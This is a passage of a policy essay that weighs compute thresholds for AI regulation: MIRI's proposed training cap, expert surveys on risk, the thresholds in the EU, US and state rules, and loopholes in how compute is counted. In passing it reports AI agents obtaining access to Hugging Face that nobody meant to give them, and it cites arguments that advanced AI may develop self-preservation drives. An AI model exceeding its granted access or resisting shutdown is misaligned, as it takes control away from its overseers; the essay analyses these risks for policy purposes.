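Assuming that each order of magnitude is equally likely affects the result as much as the choice of endpoints does. If every individual amount between 10^24 and 10^30 were equally likely instead, nearly all the probability would be close to the top of the range, and the chance that a cap of 10^26 is too high would be about 1 in 10,000. Spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude is still an assumption, though it is the more natural one when the uncertainty covers a factor of a million.

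P is the probability that developers could build a dangerous system without breaking the rule, not the probability of catastrophe. For a catastrophe to happen, somebody would still have to train a model that large with good enough methods, and the model would have to cause harm. But when the harm is extinction, P = 0.33 is tolerable only if those further steps are very unlikely. This is the strongest part of MIRI's case, because it holds under a wide range of assumptions and doesn't require anyone to know how much compute is dangerous.

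### Lost benefits and difficult enforcement

A low cap would have definite drawbacks and would reduce risk by an uncertain amount. New general-purpose models might speed up medical research, help to repair software flaws or make people richer, and a treaty that lasted for decades would delay these benefits. MIRI accepts that its proposal gives up useful abilities, imposes costs on industry and financial markets, and ends America's lead in AI. But it says people could keep using existing models, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. The treaty also allows exceptions, some of them above the cap, for activities such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations.

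These exceptions only partly reduce the loss, because much of the value of recent AI comes from general-purpose models. Whether the remaining loss is acceptable depends on p in the inequality above. Someone who thinks the cap prevents a 10% chance of extinction will give the lost benefits little weight, while someone who puts that chance at one in a billion may reject the cap because of them.

Critics also doubt that governments could enforce the treaty. MIRI thinks that clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and that clusters of 10,000 probably are too. It is unsure about 1,000 and expects difficulty below 100. It concedes that inspectors probably cannot monitor clusters of 16 reliably. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell threefold each year, the limit would have to drop from 16 chips to about 5 after one year, and to less than a single H100 after three, to keep the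 same control. The research ban is supposed to stop that fall, but inspectors would find it much harder to detect an algorithm than a data centre. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that people could also get ideas for better algorithms by studying existing models.

MIRI replies that relatively few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, have the skills for this research. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. That might work for some years, but it requires the kind of surveillance that makes other critics fear authoritarian abuse. MIRI responds to those critics that an unregulated race could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This argument persuades only people who already expect superintelligence, because anyone else would be accepting surveillance to prevent a danger they don't believe in.

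No treaty of this kind can work without the United States and China, and MIRI wrote in 2025 that neither was worried enough to agree to one. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It proposes starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information and tracking chips within each country.

### Lines already crossed

Sceptics can point out that people have warned about particular models before. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld the full version because it feared misuse, such as the mass production of fake news. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In March 2023 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic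 risks, asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but they did not. GPT-4 was the first model above 10^25 FLOP, and none of the roughly 30 models that had passed that level by 2025 is known to have caused a catastrophe.

OpenAI was worried about ordinary abuse and wanted time to study it. The letter asked for time to develop safety rules and did not claim that the next model would be catastrophic. So neither warning was a clear prediction that turned out to be false. But both show that people find it hard to judge the danger of a model slightly better than any they have seen, and that thresholds tend to look too low in hindsight. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident that danger begins at a particular number of operations.

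Crossing one line without disaster is only a limited reason to expect the next line to be safe. In the model above, crossing 10^25 safely removes the lowest order of magnitude from the range and cuts the probability that a cap of 10^26 is too high from 0.33 to 0.20. But the probability that danger begins within the next order of magnitude rises slightly, from 1/6 to 1/5, because the same total probability is now spread over five orders of magnitude instead of six. Only evidence that the whole range is too low would reverse this rise. Nobody would be left to record a crossing that killed everyone, so the historical record is better evidence about moderate catastrophes, which would have left survivors.

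### Is power the real limit?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI becomes suddenly more dangerous past some threshold. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, like electricity and the internet, as people and institutions slowly adapt to it. They distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. A very capable system can do little without access to money, machines and networks, and people can decide how much access to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer to limit what systems may do and to strengthen society's defences. They oppose trying to stop the spread of AI because they think such limits would be hard to enforce and would concentrate control among a few people or organisations.

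If they are right, no amount of training compute is dangerous in itself, and it is a mistake to look for the lowest dangerous amount. The Hugging Face break-in counts against part of their view, because the agents used their ability to obtain access that nobody had meant to give them. People may therefore have less control over a system's power as its ability grows. But overpowering humanity would take many further steps that no system has taken.

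MIRI also doubts that defences can keep up. Like Pilz and colleagues, it thinks some technologies may favour the attacker. It goes further in saying that superintelligence would be "overwhelmingly likely" to produce at least one technology too dangerous to defend against. It gives examples, such as advanced nanotechnology, but no estimate that others could check.

The model can include this disagreement as a probability, q, that no amount of compute is dangerous by itself, which multiplies every figure in the table by 1 − q. Someone who is 90% confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's view would lower the chance that a cap of 10^26 is too high from 0.33 to 0.03. For a danger as great as extinction, 0.03 is still far above what regulators accept in aviation or nuclear power, so being fairly sure that AI is a normal technology is not enough to dismiss a cap. A critic also needs to show that the cap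 would fail, or that governments would reduce more risk by putting the same effort into defences.

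## What have surveys of experts found about thresholds?

Someone's estimate of the probability that a compute cap is too high depends on how much compute they think could be dangerous, so it would help to know what experts believe. Since 2022, researchers have surveyed several hundred experts and forecasters about thresholds, catastrophic risks and particular dangerous abilities. None of the researchers asked how little compute could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The answers do show what kinds of thresholds experts want, how much their risk estimates differ, and how accurate some of their forecasts have been.

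### Ninety-eight statements

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the subject. The team, from GovAI, the OECD and Oxford, invited 379 people to take part in September and October 2024, and 166 did. About 70% of those invited belonged to a network of experts that advises the OECD, and the rest were AI researchers from universities, companies and research institutes. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

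On average, participants wanted different thresholds for different purposes (1.13). They thought panels of governments, companies, academics and other affected groups should set them (1.08), and opposed leaving this to companies alone (−1.43) or governments alone (−0.42). They supported capability thresholds (1.13), risk thresholds (1.07) and "red lines" (1.01), which the survey defined as abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. They were much less sure about using training compute as a threshold.

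| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Thresholds should account for uncertainty, for example by adding safety margins | 1.38 |
| The limits of existing model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.21 |
| Nobody should use training compute alone to decide whether a system's risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Companies should do further risk assessments when a model passes a compute threshold | 0.97 |
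| Compute thresholds should pick out systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Scaling laws should inform compute thresholds | 0.31 |
| Training compute should define some thresholds | 0.28 |
| There should be at least two tiers of compute threshold | 0.24 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

Participants disagreed more about whether training compute should define some thresholds than about any other statement. Their answers were spread out but not polarised, with a standard deviation of 0.97, compared with 2 if half had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed. More than 12% answered "I don't know" to each of the two statements about the number of compute thresholds, the highest shares in the survey.

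Support for compute thresholds depended heavily on the wording of the statement. Participants barely supported them in general, were more favourable when the statement gave them a limited role, and clearly opposed relying on compute alone. Quoting only one of these results could therefore mislead. Together, the answers fit Heim and Koessler's proposal to use compute as a first filter.

That is weaker support for the proposal than it seems. Heim answered the survey, as did Anderljung, who had written a paper on risk thresholds with Koessler and Schuett. The survey also never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the question out may have suggested they are.

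On average, company employees slightly opposed using compute to choose systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else supported it (0.79). The averages reported for comparisons like this one are all multiples of 1/12 for company employees and 1/33 for the others, which suggests the groups were as small as 12 and 33 people.

The survey established only that experts like the idea of safety margins. The statement they rated did not specify how large a margin should be or whether to measure it in compute, test scores or probability. Someone who wanted to lower a threshold by 10% and someone who wanted to lower it a thousandfold could both have strongly agreed.

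No statement mentioned elicitation by name. The closest one was about the limits of model evaluations, which could mean poor prompting and small token budgets but also leaked test questions or badly chosen tasks. Company employees agreed with it less (0.67) than other participants did (1.45). Participants also wanted evaluators to retest models regularly (1.41), which would catch some of the ability people learn to draw out after release. Nobody asked participants how much ability they thought a typical test misses.

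From July to October 2024, 45 people, including Hooker and Heim, answered a public consultation in their own words. Three thought compute thresholds were enough by themselves, four strongly opposed them, and 26 wanted to combine them with other kinds of threshold.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

A forecasting study can estimate the risk associated with a given AI ability. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again for thirteen scenarios in which tests in early 2026 showed that language models had some new ability.

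The median expert put the probability at 0.3% for the year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if models could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Several other abilities raised the estimate by a similar amount.

Safeguards changed experts' estimates almost as much as AI ability did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a particular live virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also guarded against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

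Most participants expected the virology result after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had matched the best team by April 2025, only months after the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks models had probably also reached another of the thirteen abilities by then.

It is tempting to conclude that the yearly risk had therefore risen to 1.5%. Suppose one expert held both median views, and let q be the probability that models would reach the ability in time. Then:

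0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × (risk if models did not reach it)

The last term can't be negative, so q can be at most 0.2. An expert who thought the ability had at most a one-in-five chance of arriving should have raised the estimate to 1.5% after learning that it had arrived.

A later panel gave a much lower estimate. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists some months after o3 passed the test. They asked how likely it was that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, the same as the first panel's estimate before it considered any new ability.

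The second panel was drawn partly from different kinds of people, some of whom may not have known about the virology result. Experts may also take an ability less seriously once models have it and nothing terrible has happened. Either way, the 1.5% doesn't measure the virology score's effect on the world.

Parry and colleagues mainly tested whether people could predict the result of the laboratory trial with 153 novices. The median forecaster expected 12% of the novices without language models and 27% of those with them to complete the three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters were closest, with median forecasts of 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest, with 30% and 40%. These groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

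Experts in one study underestimated by years how soon models would match virologists on a test, while a later panel greatly overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory. A regulator therefore cannot correct expert forecasts by assuming that they always err in the same direction.

After learning the trial's result, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters also estimated the risk if a future trial found greater success. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the novices completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% of those with language models did, and 1.3% if half did. These estimates rise steadily with the success rate, with no obvious point at which a system becomes dangerous. Forecasters expected the success rate with language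 models to reach only 7% in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

These biological forecasts are not independent of the six-factor model of bioterrorism, whose author, Righetti, also worked on the first forecasting study and the trial. In his report, Righetti thanks Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute for helping to run a forecasting survey. Much of the evidence comes from a small group of researchers, so agreement between their studies is weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected researchers would be.

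### Why 20% and 0.12% stayed apart

Estimates of extinction risk differ far more than estimates of epidemics. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on extinction risk, in which opponents worked together to find out exactly why they disagreed and what evidence would change their minds. Eleven participants were "concerned" experts and eleven were "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters.

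Over eight weeks, the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The median skeptic gave 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The discussions explained little of this change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after GPT-4.

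Participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR's tests would show that AI had reached a certain level of autonomy. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

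The two sides understood each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of their disagreement. They differed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced system, and how well society would respond. Compute bears directly only on the first of these, so two people could agree on how many operations it takes to train a superintelligence and still disagree enormously about whether it would kill anyone.

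The two groups were much closer in their forecasts for the next thousand years. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being in that time, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. The skeptics mostly assumed that the world changes slowly, and many thought their own estimates of existential risk were worryingly high.

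Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, offers a simpler explanation: many AI experts do not know the arguments. He surveyed 111 researchers and engineers, most of them academics, and their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that its users can switch off, and the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, including self-preservation. Only 21% of the participants knew much about "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would all have reason to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Participants who were less familiar with it were more likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks.

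But the correlation was weak (−0.23), so differences in familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Causation may also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field gave participants one of four short articles to read, and their opinions barely changed. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration spent weeks on the arguments and kept their views, which is further evidence against ignorance as the main explanation.

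In Field's survey, 77% of participants thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time. But 43% said that people generally overstate the risks, so some participants must have thought researchers should be concerned even though they considered the risks overstated.

### One year, five years, a million deaths

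*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to rights or democracy on a comparable scale.

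The panel estimated that if governments and companies carried on as before, 18 of 24 kinds of risk would each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The average estimate was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. Both averages fell to about 12% when the panel assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions, and even then none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

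The first biosecurity panel's starting estimate was a yearly risk of 0.3%, which comes to 1.5% over five years. The Delphi figure for weapons and cyberattacks is 14 times as high, partly because the Delphi category covers far more than epidemics. For example, a very expensive cyberattack would count even if nobody died.

Another part of the difference may arise because the biosecurity study reported medians, while Saeri and colleagues reported averages, which a few high estimates can raise sharply. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the median is 1% and the average is 9.9%.

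The choice of experts can also affect the results. Some members of the Delphi panel had nominated themselves, and all of them rated only risks in their own fields, which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge could have raised the estimates. About 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and most of his safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. The Forecasting Research Institute chose its 22 collaborators because they disagreed, so we can't infer from the gap between the two groups, 20% versus 0.12%, how many experts hold either view.

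Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes and had fairly similar views of the typical level of harm. They suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that the Delphi method could not, but the 2023 attempt at adversarial collaboration gives little reason to expect that.

### A median opinion is not a margin

To work out a safety margin for a compute cap, a regulator needs an estimate of the smallest dangerous amount of compute. Even if a survey had collected such estimates, their median would be a poor guide. Suppose five experts put the amount at 10^23, 10^25, 10^28, 10^30 and 10^33 FLOP. A cap of 10^26 would be a hundred times lower than the median, but two of the five experts think a developer could build a dangerous system without exceeding it. If all five are equally likely to be right, there is a 40% chance that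 the cap is too high.

For a severe enough harm, the lowest estimates matter most, and surveys measure those least reliably. There are few of them, they depend heavily on who agreed to take part, and one careless answer can change the result.

Surveying more experts would make the average more precise, but it would not correct a mistake the experts share. Saeri and colleagues report an average of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval describes how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. A panel four times as large would roughly halve the interval's width. The researchers call their figures a summary of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

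The answers also go out of date quickly. Participants in the thresholds survey answered in autumn 2024, before GPT-5 outperformed a model that had probably used more training compute. The Delphi panel finished in November 2025, before any model had completed AISI's simulated network attack and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The same experts might be more worried now, or they might point out that neither event caused a catastrophe.

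A better survey could ask each expert for the probability that 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a system capable of a defined catastrophe, then repeat the question for 10^25, 10^26 and higher. It would have to specify which year's training methods to assume and how much compute the system could use at run time, since both change the answer. Although the answers would still be opinions, a regulator could use them to see how likely each expert thought it was that a given cap was too high, without assuming that every order of magnitude is equally likely.

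### Is there anything better than judgement?

There are no past cases to count for a catastrophe that has never happened. Defenders of expert surveys can fairly say that every alternative relies on judgement too, including the thresholds in law, MIRI's cap and the six-factor model of bioterrorism. A structured survey at least makes people write down their estimates and reasons, so others can challenge them. Saeri and colleagues argue that the Delphi method suits subjects where data are scarce and conditions change fast, and that repeated rounds remove disagreements caused only by misread definitions.

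Researchers can also check forecasters on events that do happen and give more weight to those who do well, but accuracy about near events may be a poor guide to accuracy about catastrophes. Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 people who had predicted the laboratory trial best. This group's median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18%, not far from the whole panel's 0.3%, but its members disagreed widely. The middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70.

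After forecasters had seen the trial's result and one another's estimates, their forecasts of the outbreak risk covered a much narrower range. This is more encouraging if the evidence persuaded them than if they simply moved towards the group, but the study can't separate the two explanations. Historical evidence doesn't settle the disagreement either. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament disagreed about how often biological disasters had happened and which period to count.

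Experts in the thresholds survey gave only moderate support to basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), about the same as for using limits from other industries (0.61) or weighing costs against benefits (0.59).

Still, a government that has to set a limit this year can't wait for a measurement that may never exist. A range of estimates from people who have explained their reasoning is a better basis for the limit than a round number from a drafting committee, provided the government considers the whole range instead of simply adopting the median. It would also have to keep surveying experts, since the forecast about virology was wrong within months.

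## Where do laws and bills set the compute line, and what does it do?

Nearly all the rules legislators have written or proposed set compute thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and no enacted law bans training above them. The thresholds determine which developers must test their models, publish documents and report accidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American and foreign rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that resembled industry practice became law.

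| Rule | Models and developers covered | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Above 10^23 FLOP (the Commission's guideline), if the model can produce language, or images or video from text | Keep technical documentation, respect copyright, summarise training data | Duties began in August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Above 10^25 FLOP, unless the provider rebuts the presumption; the Commission can add smaller models | Test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | Duties began in August 2025 |
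| US executive order of 2023 | Above 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training, security and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP; the fullest duties need revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
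| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Much as in California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The very largest developers | As in California, plus outside audits | Passed in 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Above 10^26 FLOP; the fuller duties need revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit | Introduced in July 2026 |
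| Anthropic's framework | Above 10^25 FLOP, and either AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Test for four kinds of risk, publish the results, hire an independent evaluator | Proposal of June 2026, later turned into a draft bill |

Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that Illinois adopted the transparency requirements of California and New York and added audits to check that companies follow their own safety policies. California gives companies 15 days to report an accident, or 24 hours in urgent cases, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*.

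The FRONTIER Act also has a top tier for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A licensed private organisation would assess whether each developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. This test sets no fixed limit on risk, so a model with enormous expected benefits could pass despite a substantial chance of catastrophe.

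Semafor reported in September 2026 that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting a rival Senate bill. It may take another approach, but they had not yet released the text.

### Why 10^25 and 10^26?

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP corresponds to the leading models of 2023. Under the AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. When negotiators agreed on the text, the European Commission said the threshold would cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and that nobody yet understood the abilities of such models well enough.

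The American order set a threshold of 10^26 without explanation, to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition. No publicly known model had reached that threshold, so the order targeted the next generation of models.

California borrowed the figure for Senate Bill 1047, which also set a training-cost threshold of $100 million. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that the legislature passed the bill and the governor vetoed it. In his 2024 veto message, Gavin Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute line. SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose what they are doing, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to take reasonable care to prevent disasters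 and to be able to shut their models down.

Hooker's complaint that no government has explained its threshold is therefore slightly too strong for the EU. But both thresholds were chosen by looking at the models that existed at the time, not by estimating how much compute a catastrophe would take.

### Triggers and certificates

A compute line can work as a trigger, meaning somebody has to examine every model above it. It can also work as a certificate, meaning everyone treats the models below it as safe. An airport metal detector is meant as a trigger, but in practice it is also a certificate, because guards rarely search passengers who don't set it off.

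A compute line can be useful for deciding which models to examine even if it is poor evidence that the models below it are safe. Suppose 60 models are above the line and six of them are dangerous, while 1,000 are below it and three of those are dangerous. Examining the 60 models above the line would find two thirds of the dangerous ones. A model picked at random from below the line would be safe 99.7% of the time, but someone who wants to do harm could seek out one of the three dangerous ones.

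European law comes closest to using compute alone as a trigger. A provider must notify the Commission when its model passes 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission can also place a model trained with less compute in the same category because of its abilities, number of users or other features.

California's law gives officials no way to add a model below its compute threshold, even if the model worries them. The law doesn't declare such models safe, but it wouldn't cover a dangerous one trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold.

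The FRONTIER Act goes further by instructing a new Under Secretary of Commerce to set the line at the level that best includes the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out those that do not. An official who claimed to have done this would be certifying that models and developers below the line do not present catastrophic risk.

Federal pre-emption, which stops states from passing their own rules, can have a similar effect. If Congress regulated only models above 10^26 FLOP and barred states from regulating smaller ones, no American safety law would apply to the smaller models, regardless of their capabilities. thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, objects that the FRONTIER Act would override state laws permanently and leave enforcement to an official who might not want to enforce anything. Anthropic's framework recommends pre-empting only the functions that Congress takes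 over, and says that obeying the federal rules should not give a company immunity under state law.

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposes using compute to trigger testing. Amodei compares the system to the way American regulators certify aircraft. A qualified outsider would test models above a compute threshold for cyber risk, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Whether the government could block a release would depend on the test results, not on compute alone.

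Most compute thresholds in laws and bills trigger legal duties rather than ban training. The main exceptions are treaty proposals such as MIRI's, which would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. A cap works only if the models below it are safe, so justifying one requires showing that they are, which is much harder than justifying a threshold that only triggers legal duties.

### How many models are above the lines?

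Any count is an estimate. About 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects 165 by the end of 2028. If the first figure is for the middle of 2025 and growth is steady, the number in December 2026 is:

30 × (165/30)^(1.5/3.5) ≈ 60

Outside estimates suggest that the first models passed 10^26 FLOP in early 2025, about two years after GPT-4 passed 10^25. If the number of models above 10^26 keeps trailing the number above 10^25 by one and a half to two years, 20 to 30 models have now passed 10^26. Many more have passed the Commission's 10^23 threshold, since 50 to 100 had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025.

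These are counts of models, and the models belong to far fewer companies.

### Sacks against Anthropic

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thinks 10^25 is now far too low. In October 2026 he said that some ideas in the draft bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

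Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he pointed out that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed line of 10^25, and that large companies can more easily afford to comply than small ones. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean opinion piece, also quotes him as saying that a startup that fine-tunes an open-weight model trained with 10^25 FLOP would presumably inherit "the full weight of the regime". He called this regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to hurt its rivals.

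Sacks is right about how far a fixed line falls behind the frontier. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes 3.3 years. A line set at the frontier when GPT-4 appeared in March 2023 would therefore be a hundred times below it by the middle of 2026. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs $7 million, which a well-funded startup can afford.

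His claim about startups is weaker because it leaves out the financial half of the test. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer must also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A startup below both figures has no obligations, whatever model it fine-tunes. The draft bill could differ from the framework, but Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, says it translates the framework's ideas into legislative language (thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

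Sacks's case is stronger about what would happen eventually. The revenue threshold would rise only with inflation, while the AI industry is growing much faster, so more companies would cross it every year. Some would be ordinary software companies that sell products built on another company's model. The framework applies to companies that "develop" models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP, but it is unclear whether fine-tuning counts as developing.

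But the gap between 10^25 and 10^27 matters only if the line is meant to pick out the leading companies. If it is meant to find dangerous models, what matters is how much a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do, and better methods keep increasing that. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the slowest of the usual estimates for recent models, such a model in December 2026 would match one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP by the methods of March 2023. A line at 10^27 would be enough to regulate the frontier companies, according to OhmyNews, but it could miss strong models from developers who use compute efficiently. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, fell below even the European line.

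*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* makes the usual argument for compute lines, that small companies, universities and individual researchers cannot afford to cross them. This was convincing for a line at 10^26 in 2024 but is less so for one at 10^25 in 2026, and Anthropic's proposal relies on its revenue and spending tests to exempt these groups.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) would drop compute thresholds altogether. It has money in many AI startups and a clear interest in how the rules treat them. The firm's *To help AI startups compete, use revenue-based thresholds* argues that many existing thresholds fail to exempt small companies, in some cases because they will not keep pace with change. In *What counts as an AI startup*, two members of the firm add that limits on compute or training cost do not separate small developers from large ones, and suggest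 using revenue instead.

Revenue is a good measure of who can afford lawyers and auditors. It is a poor measure of danger, because a laboratory can spend billions of its investors' money before it sells anything. The small differences between the American proposals matter a great deal here. Take a laboratory that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, has no revenue and spends $5 billion a year:

| Rule | Size test | Does the laboratory have the fuller duties? |
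|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Revenue | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Revenue and spending | No |
| Anthropic's framework | Revenue or spending | Yes |

Other people would prefer to regulate by tested ability alone. Anthropic allows for this in its framework, since the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and a capability threshold might then make more sense. But somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether such a rule applies to it. A law that covered only dangerous models would first have to make every developer run the tests, including the small ones that Sacks wants to protect, or use some simpler measure to decide which developers must test first.

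Anthropic's models would be covered at 10^25, 10^26 or 10^27, so the lower number adds no burden for Anthropic and may burden its rivals. But a company that sincerely believed smaller models were becoming dangerous would propose the same number, so the accusation of regulatory capture doesn't settle where the line should be.

### What goes into the total

Even a well-chosen compute threshold fails if developers can do the same work without all of the compute being counted. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine four techniques that could make this possible: fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding a small model into a larger one, and using more compute at run time.

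The FRONTIER Act counts the compute from the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, even when different companies do them. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes the weights, and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25. Neither has used 10^26, but the second company's model has taken 1.1 × 10^26 in total, so it crosses the line. This prevents two companies from staying under the line by splitting a run between them. It also means that if the original model is already above the line, even the lightest fine-tuning could produce another covered model, which is what Sacks complained about.

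Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP of further training. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The drawback is that a little fine-tuning can greatly improve a model's ability at a particular task, as it did with Toolformer.

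Distillation, in which a student model is trained on a teacher model's output, is a form of reuse. Generating 10^12 tokens of worked examples with a 10^11-parameter teacher takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and training a 10^10-parameter student on them takes another 6 × 10^22. The AI Act's recitals count the compute used to generate the examples but not the compute used to train the teacher, so the total is 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP even if training the teacher took 10^26. Counting the teacher's training as well would put thousands of small models above the line, most of them harmless.

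A developer can also join several models into one. If eight separately trained models each used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the combined system used 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If a law refers to "the original training run", as the FRONTIER Act does, a lawyer could argue that there were eight runs and none crossed the line.

Expansion lowers the real total. Suppose a developer trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, adds parameters until it has 120 billion, and continues for another 5 trillion tokens:

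(6 × 3 × 10^10 × 10^13) + (6 × 1.2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12) = 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP

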